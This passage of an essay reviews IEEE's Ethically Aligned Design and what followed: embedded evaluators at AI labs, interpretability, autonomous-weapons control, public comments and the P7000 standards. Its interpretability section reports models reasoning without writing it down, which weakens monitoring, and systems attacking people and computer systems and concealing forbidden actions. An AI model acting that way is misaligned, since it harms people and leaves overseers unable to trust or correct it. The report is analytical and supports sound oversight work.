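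The new arrangements, however, are narrower than a board that stays with a project. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its visit lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.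 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

The committee asked for "impartial experts" but did not discuss who would pay them, a question now under debate. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter stating that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better. The committee had also hoped that boards would follow standards set by the whole field.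 In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

The first big result of the Anthropic arrangement concerned something close to rapid self-improvement, one of the committee's triggers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

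This is a problem for the committee's distinction between safety research, which should be open, and everything else. The evidence outsiders would need to check METR's conclusion about risk is also evidence about how to build AI faster, so it falls into both categories. Having trusted reviewers see the material and publish their judgement is a reasonable workaround, but readers then have to take more on trust than the committee's talk of open scientific communication suggests.

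### Understanding how models reason

The second research goal, systems whose reasoning operators can understand, has fared worse. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

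Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other programs can read it, which for a while gave developers a partial substitute that nobody on the committee seems to have foreseen. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

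The committee wanted monitors to serve only as fail-safes. Its rule assumed that a team could know a system was safe before relying on any monitor. Developers who lack that knowledge have to rely on monitors more than the committee would have liked. Lindsey's account of Claude and other systems attacking real people and computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions shows that monitors are needed. Those incidents bear out the warning about unintended behaviour, but they do not settle the more specific prediction that capable systems seek resources or self-preservation by default.

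### Delegated decisions and a late permission to fire

The weapons committee began with definitions, because governments often cite the lack of agreed definitions as a reason to put off any international control. It defined autonomy as the delegation of decisions to a machine. By this definition, the worrying kind of autonomy is no more complicated than a chess program's, because all it requires is that nobody has decided in advance what the machine should do in every position. Autonomy can also differ between the functions of one weapon. A system might search for targets by itself but leave the choice of target to a person, or the reverse. The definition is useful because it focuses attention on who decides what, and because new technology will not make it obsolete.

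The phrase "in the loop", which describes a person who must approve an attack, was harder to define. Suppose a weapon requests permission to fire, and its operator agrees several minutes later. By then the target may have moved, or a child may have walked into view. The operator could check the scene again, but this would take more mental effort at a critical moment. Or the weapon could determine whether too much has changed, but this would give the machine part of the decision. The committee also asked whether one permission covers a single shot or lets the weapon pursue the target indefinitely. It proposed that militaries, humanitarian organisations and others work out good practice at a joint workshop.

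The committee guessed that a delay of less than a second would be acceptable in most cases. A delay that short keeps the information from becoming outdated, but an operator who approves an attack within a second of being asked can hardly have thought about it. Permission is meaningful only if the operator has had time to understand the situation and it has not changed since, and fast combat may not allow both.

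### Records, markings and escalation

The autonomous weapons committee called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, whereas the law committee was content with human oversight of only some kinds of AI. A commander would have to be present and aware of circumstances on the ground as they unfold. But the committee listed "appropriate human judgment" beside "meaningful human control" as if they meant much the same thing, though the phrases represent opposite sides of the main dispute. The US Department of Defense uses "appropriate human judgment" in its policy on autonomous weapons, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

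Several recommendations are meant to help identify the person responsible. Logs should record which user authorised what, and the equipment that stores authorisations should be tamper-proof. The part that makes a weapon wait for a human should not be separate from the rest of its hardware, since otherwise someone could remove it and have a fully autonomous weapon. Small drones with no obvious owner are well suited to secret attacks, so each weapon should carry marks on the outside, on the inside and in its software that identify whoever deployed it. These marks would help investigators after an attack by a government that follows the rules, but a government planning a secret attack would have good reason to remove them.

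The committee's best argument against these weapons is that a fight between them can escalate faster than anyone on either side understands, because each side removes the people who slow its reactions. The committee compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid automated trading. It suggested limits on ammunition or on the number of machines in a group, automatic "circuit breakers" and ways for opponents to communicate. It also worried that if a few people can launch any number of weapons, the result could be a weapon of mass destruction, which could carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse.

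Ethically Aligned Design places much of the responsibility on engineers. The committee thought professional codes cover how members behave but often overlook what they build, and wanted the codes to cover the choice to work on technology that threatens humanity. Engineers should know their customers, find out who is funding the work and what it is for, and consider foreseeable misuse. Those who knowingly contribute to a semi-autonomous weapon may be able to justify their work on the ground that it supports human decisions. This defence is shaky for many individuals, because software that recognises a vehicle works equally well whether or not a person confirms the shot, and its author rarely decides which way the customer will use it.

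### Whether the chapter is consistent

The committee called it unethical to design autonomous weapons for use against people. It also explained how to mark autonomous weapons, secure them against hackers and limit their ammunition, and recommended a comprehensive set of protocols for verifying them. These recommendations seem to cover the same weapons it had condemned.

Most of the conflict goes away if one separates the kinds of weapon, which the committee did only in passing:

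| Weapon | The committee's position |
|---|---|
| Autonomous, for use against people | Unethical to design |
| Semi-autonomous, for use against people | Permissible if an operator keeps control of the critical functions, for example through a hardware lock |
| Autonomous, defensive, for use against objects | Permissible if a commander is present and aware of the situation |
| Autonomous, offensive, for use against objects | Unethical if beyond meaningful human control |

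The advice on verification has a legitimate use for missile defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which the committee discussed. These systems should be tested because they detect and intercept incoming fire within seconds, so an operator can do little more than switch them off.

The committee illustrates its advice on knowing one's customer with a warlord who identifies members of an opposing tribe by their DNA, phones or looks, but that weapon is in the first row of the table, and the right advice would be not to build it. The distinction between people and objects is also less clear than the table suggests, because an object such as a tank has people inside it.

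One of the issues the chapter lists is that treating forbidden weapons as legitimate sets a dangerous precedent, and a published IEEE method for verifying them would probably make them look more legitimate. The committee could reasonably have argued that some governments will build these weapons anyway and that safer ones would do less harm, but that argument conflicts with the chapter's concern about precedent.

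### The case for autonomous weapons

One of the best-known opponents of the committee's position, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist Ronald Arkin, sat on the Initiative's executive committee. He has argued for years that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, and that it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it.

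Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He designed an "ethical governor" for robots, a component that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that would break them. He expected robots to work beside soldiers in narrow tasks such as clearing buildings. He has supported a moratorium until the technology is good enough, but he opposes a permanent ban because, if such robots would save civilians, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

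The committee did not really answer this. It asserted without argument that respect for persons "precludes" autonomous weapons that target people. It also relied on these weapons being unpredictable, which better engineering might change. If a robot made half as many mistakes as a frightened young soldier, the people it spared would have good reason to prefer it.

Arkin's argument compares one robot with one soldier, while the committee's best points concern what happens when there are many robots. A machine that never fires in panic can still take part in an escalation that nobody chose. An ethical governor blocks unlawful attacks only as long as the government that owns it leaves the rules alone, whereas a government that orders soldiers to commit a massacre has to persuade each of them. The argument is strongest for a few robots under a government that respects the law. It is much weaker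 where the government does not, and both kinds of government will have these weapons once they are cheap to copy.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draw up "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but the Geneva timetable left almost no time for one, because states would still have to negotiate it even if the group agreed on the elements. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but the United States and Russia voted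 against it.

The text before the experts in 2025 would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is looser than the IEEE committee's demand for control over every attack, and it could allow a robot like Arkin's if the robot worked as intended. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been closer to the IEEE committee's position since 2021, when it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricting all others.

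## The public comments and the later versions

IEEE gave the public twelve weeks to respond to Version 1. Comments were due by e-mail by 6 March 2017, and IEEE promised to publish them by 10 April, in time for the committees to consider them before a meeting at the University of Texas at Austin on 5 and 6 June. By the deadline IEEE had received more than two hundred pages of feedback. The *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*, from the campaign group Privacy International, was among the responses.

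### Objections from Japan

One of the most detailed responses came after the deadline. Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura held workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo between 21 April and 3 May, and intended the results for the Austin meeting. Of the 44 participants, 23 were academics and most of the others came from public bodies, companies and the media. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017; the Japanese means "comments from participants") lists each remark with the speaker's field and does not try to merge the participants' views, so the comments often contradict each other.

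Participants disagreed about the chapter on superintelligence. Officials and computer scientists said that mentioning AGI made the draft seem to be about the future and robbed it of practical force. A media participant wanted to move the chapter to the end. Others defended it because the public worries about superintelligence and because little else in the draft was specific to AI. An industry participant said that companies wanted to adopt machine learning at once, and that a clear line between AGI and ordinary software would free them from worries about AGI. One computer scientist complained instead that the chapter was too short-sighted and hardly about AGI at all. Version 2 kept the chapter in fourth place.

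One academic objected to the title of the weapons chapter, "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", because "reframing" gave the impression that the IEEE had accepted these weapons. A media participant asked why the committee did not call for a ban, and what principle decided when such a weapon would be acceptable. The participant said that Japan had not had this debate, so people needed a clear position to argue for or against. This was a fair request, because it is hard to work out which weapons the committee condemned. Another criticism was that the weapons in the chapter were dated, because attackers can now choose targets by profiling personal data. This was less fair, since the warlord the committee described did roughly that. Version 2 kept the title. According to *Ethical Robot Design v.2*, a review for the *Robotics Law Journal* by Dent-Spargo (2018), the chapter still asked for meaningful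 human control over attacks.

Several academics thought the data chapter lagged behind the EU's GDPR and some twenty years of international discussion. They wanted the committee to focus on what AI changes and to worry about governments as well as companies, citing Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance. Version 2 discussed the GDPR and the use of AI by police and intelligence agencies, but by Dent-Spargo's account it said only that such use should be balanced and transparent. The GDPR was also about to take effect, so the committee had reason to discuss it regardless of the workshops.

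The most interesting exchange was about explanations. One computer scientist said that AI systems could not yet explain themselves in words, and suggested learning from medicine, where people trust a drug because of its observed effects. An official wanted governments to fund both research into how systems reach their results and large numbers of trials. Another computer scientist proposed simulating accidents, much as AlphaGo had learned from simulated games of go, but an official replied that cars and the real world are different from go. Another suggestion was to introduce self-driving vehicles first in depopulated areas and on long-distance lorry routes, where people need them most, and to use the data to build trust.

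A track record is good evidence that a car is safe enough to allow on the road. It is much less useful to someone who has been refused a loan, because it shows how often the bank's system errs but not whether it erred in their case. IEEE did not adopt track records as a replacement for explanations. The First Edition's principle on accountability requires systems to provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made", which is stricter than anything the workshop's participants thought possible.

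Participants also doubted that engineers would follow the draft. One official said industry was keeping its distance because it feared that accepting so much accountability would hurt it. Developers would find lists of permitted and forbidden practices, or a collection of cases, easier to use, since grey areas make them timid. Some people from industry saw advantages. A ready-made framework would save consultants from working one out with each client, and a strict standard would help any company that could claim to be the only one able to meet it. That last incentive is a reason to be careful about who drafts the standard.

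Two comments concerned culture. A computer scientist asked whether a standard, which makes things uniform, could be compatible with respect for diversity. An academic familiar with engineering education said that IEEE's ethics teaching appears in Japanese textbooks, but that encouraging American-style whistleblowing would not work in Japan. The design-practice committee's plan to have staff raise concerns as an ordinary part of the job seems to meet that objection better than the superintelligence committee's plan for going to outside researchers.

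Finally, an official asked the IEEE to tell the group what it had and had not adopted, even if it could not answer every point. This would also have helped other readers, who can see from the published comments what people asked for but have to guess which requests changed the text.

### Version 2

Calvo and Peters, in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology*, give 12 December 2017 as the publication date of Version 2. This version used a new abbreviation, A/IS, for its subject, "autonomous and intelligent systems". The Initiative had grown from about 100 people to more than 250, and IEEE highlighted new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. Members still came from six continents, but from more countries.

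There were five new sections. The comments explain little of this, because four of the five already had committees at work when Version 1 appeared. The fifth, on wellbeing, developed an idea from Version 1's executive summary. Dent-Spargo's review gives some idea of what they added:

- The classical ethics committee drew on Buddhist, Shinto and Ubuntu traditions as well as Western ones. (Ubuntu is a southern African ethic centred on a person's ties to others.)
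- The affective computing committee opposed systems that isolate people, or that manipulate them emotionally or sexually without their full knowledge and consent. It wanted strict regulation of sex robots rather than a ban.
- The mixed reality committee worried about headsets and similar devices that record constantly, in private as well as in public, and produce data that police may request.
- The policy committee wanted governments to follow recognised legal norms, build up expertise, regulate for public safety and educate people about AI.
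- The wellbeing committee argued that profit and GDP leave out psychological, social and environmental effects, but found no agreed set of indicators to use alongside them.

One change does have a documented link to the comments. Version 1 had not considered the legal status of AI, and the law committee opened its new chapter with it, "based partly on the feedback", as Dent-Spargo writes. The committee asked whether the law should go on treating AI systems as property or needed a new category, and it did not recommend making them legal persons. The feedback was probably only part of the reason, since the question was already being discussed. In February 2017, while the IEEE was still collecting comments, the European Parliament had asked for a study of "electronic persons". Dent-Spargo also mentions Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia, but that came in October 2017, too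 late to have prompted the comments.

Version 2 also revised the general principles, listing five: human rights, wellbeing, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. Version 1 had combined human rights and wellbeing in its first principle. Separating them makes conflicts between the two easier to see, although an engineer still needs a rule for resolving those conflicts.

*Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, the Version 2 chapter on design practice, said that value-based design should be central to an organisation's work, on the premise that machines should serve people and not the reverse.

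### The second round of comments

IEEE also asked for comments on Version 2 and received more than three hundred pages, according to IEEE (2019). *EADv2 Feedback* prints them as submitted, apart from changes to fonts and spacing. The contributors included Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and an adviser to the Slovak deputy prime minister's office. Sixteen of the roughly seventy entries came from groups at the University of Virginia, most of them engineering students, so the page count overstates how widely the draft had spread.

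Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources for 27 years, objected to the idea of a chief values officer. She said that, in her experience of large companies, appointing one person would not solve the problem. She wanted every member of a design team to answer a page of simple questions, including what the team will refuse to do. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, listed industries in which self-regulation had failed and asked for unbiased outside checks. This supported the design-practice committee, which had asked for an independent body in 2016.

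The engineer Emil Vlad sent eighteen comments. One corrected the common assumption that a system is safe once it stops. An aircraft's flight management system has to keep working in some reduced mode, because stopping may cause an accident. Vlad also wanted engineers to build ethically neutral systems and let users load their own values as settings. He compared such systems to a knife, which is good or bad depending on who holds it. This approach would spare designers from having to find each community's norms. But a self-driving car needs default settings until its owner chooses others, and many owners never will, so whoever sets the defaults makes the ethical decision for them. The settings also affect pedestrians, who cannot change them.

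### The First Edition

The First Edition followed in March 2019. IEEE (2023) credits more than 700 volunteers with the work on all three versions, but in a 2019 statement IEEE said that over a thousand people helped write, edit and review the First Edition. The larger figure presumably includes reviewers who were not members.

The First Edition has eight general principles. Data agency, effectiveness and competence joined the five from Version 2. Data agency means that people can access their data, share it safely and keep control of their identity. Effectiveness requires evidence that a system is fit for its purpose, and competence requires its makers to specify what skills an operator needs. Most of the eight use the word "shall", whereas Version 1 had presented its principles as issues. A participant in Japan had asked for the "issues" to be replaced with a short list of things people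 must do. The change closely matches that request, but the wording would probably have become firmer anyway once the text was no longer a draft.

The larger change is that IEEE dropped the chapters on superintelligence, weapons and mixed reality, which are absent from the First Edition's table of contents. A chapter on sustainable development replaced the one on economics. The law chapter grew to 71 pages, about a quarter of the main text.

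| Version 1 proposal | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing as the metric for progress | A chapter of its own and a general principle | Still both; wellbeing is to be a "primary success criterion" |
| An algorithmic guardian for each person's data | Kept | Kept, as a "personal data or algorithmic agent" |
| Research goals and review boards for very capable AI | Chapter kept | No chapter |
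| Meaningful human control over each attack by a weapon | Chapter kept | No chapter |

The Japanese participants who thought AGI made the document less practical would have approved of dropping the chapter on it, but there is no evidence that they or anyone else persuaded the IEEE to do so. The First Edition opens with a chapter called "From Principles to Practice", and advice for systems that did not yet exist fitted poorly under that heading. The timing was unlucky, because the questions about outside review and shutdown became practical within a few years. The omission of weapons is harder to explain this way because they already existed. An IEEE research group on AI in defence took up that subject separately and published a report in 2021.

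People went on using Version 2, perhaps because it has the missing chapters. In *Human Centric AI*, Kazim and Koshiyama (2020) went through it section by section a year after the First Edition had replaced it. In *IEEE "Ethically Aligned Design"*, Ema and Nagakura (2018) reported from Japan on further workshops about the drafts.

### What the draft did for the standards

The IEEE calls both drafts and the members of the Initiative "the inspiration behind" the P7000 series of standards. When Version 1 came out, the IEEE had already approved P7000 on ethical design, P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy. Computerworld's *Dear engineers*, a news report on the draft, described one standard as in progress and two more as on the way. The published text can't have led to these early projects, but the members' discussions that produced it probably did.

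The case for the draft's influence is stronger for some of the later projects. In May 2017 the organisers of the Japanese workshops wrote of plans for P7000 and discussions about six more standards, and by December IEEE listed eleven projects. P7006, for a personal AI agent that lets people set their own terms and conditions for their data, is the same idea as the draft's algorithmic guardian. P7010 was to supply the wellbeing metrics that the executive summary had called for. P7009 was to measure a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, which is close to the superintelligence committee's fourth research goal. The other later projects covered algorithmic bias, data about students, data about employees, a shared vocabulary for ethical robotics, and "nudges", meaning a machine's attempts to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. Even for these projects, the same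 people often worked on both the draft and the standards, so it is difficult to separate the document's influence from theirs.

The IEEE published 7000 in 2021, 7002 in 2022 and 7003, on algorithmic bias, in January 2025. IEEE standards normally have ten years before they need revision, so all three should still be active in late 2026. The IEEE finished P7010 in 2020, but as a "recommended practice", its term for a document that contains recommendations rather than mandatory requirements.

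IEEE 7000 standardises a process in which a team describes how people will use the planned system, asks those it may affect which values are at stake, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. This partly answers the Japanese question about diversity, because two teams can follow the same steps and arrive at different values. It also means that a company can comply and still build something objectionable, if it has consulted people and kept the records. IEEE 7002 takes a similar approach to privacy, with assessments of a system's effects and ways to measure its privacy controls. The 2017 plan for 7003 was more technical. It included benchmarks, criteria for choosing the data used to validate an algorithm, and a statement of the algorithm's intended uses.

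The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, the strongest sign of acceptance outside the IEEE. This does not show how many companies use the standard. Organisations still have to choose to use it, as Computerworld pointed out in 2016.

Other evidence of influence tends to come from the IEEE itself. IEEE's overview of the First Edition includes praise from IBM and from Australia's chief scientist, but this is weak evidence because publishers choose which endorsements to print. In 2024 IEEE-USA, the organisation's American policy arm, cited Version 2, the First Edition and standards 7001 and 7003 in a comment on AI policy. The Initiative now continues as "Global Initiative 2.0". IEEE says it is exploring another family of standards, for generative AI and large language models, and wants to recruit a community of "AI Safety Champions".
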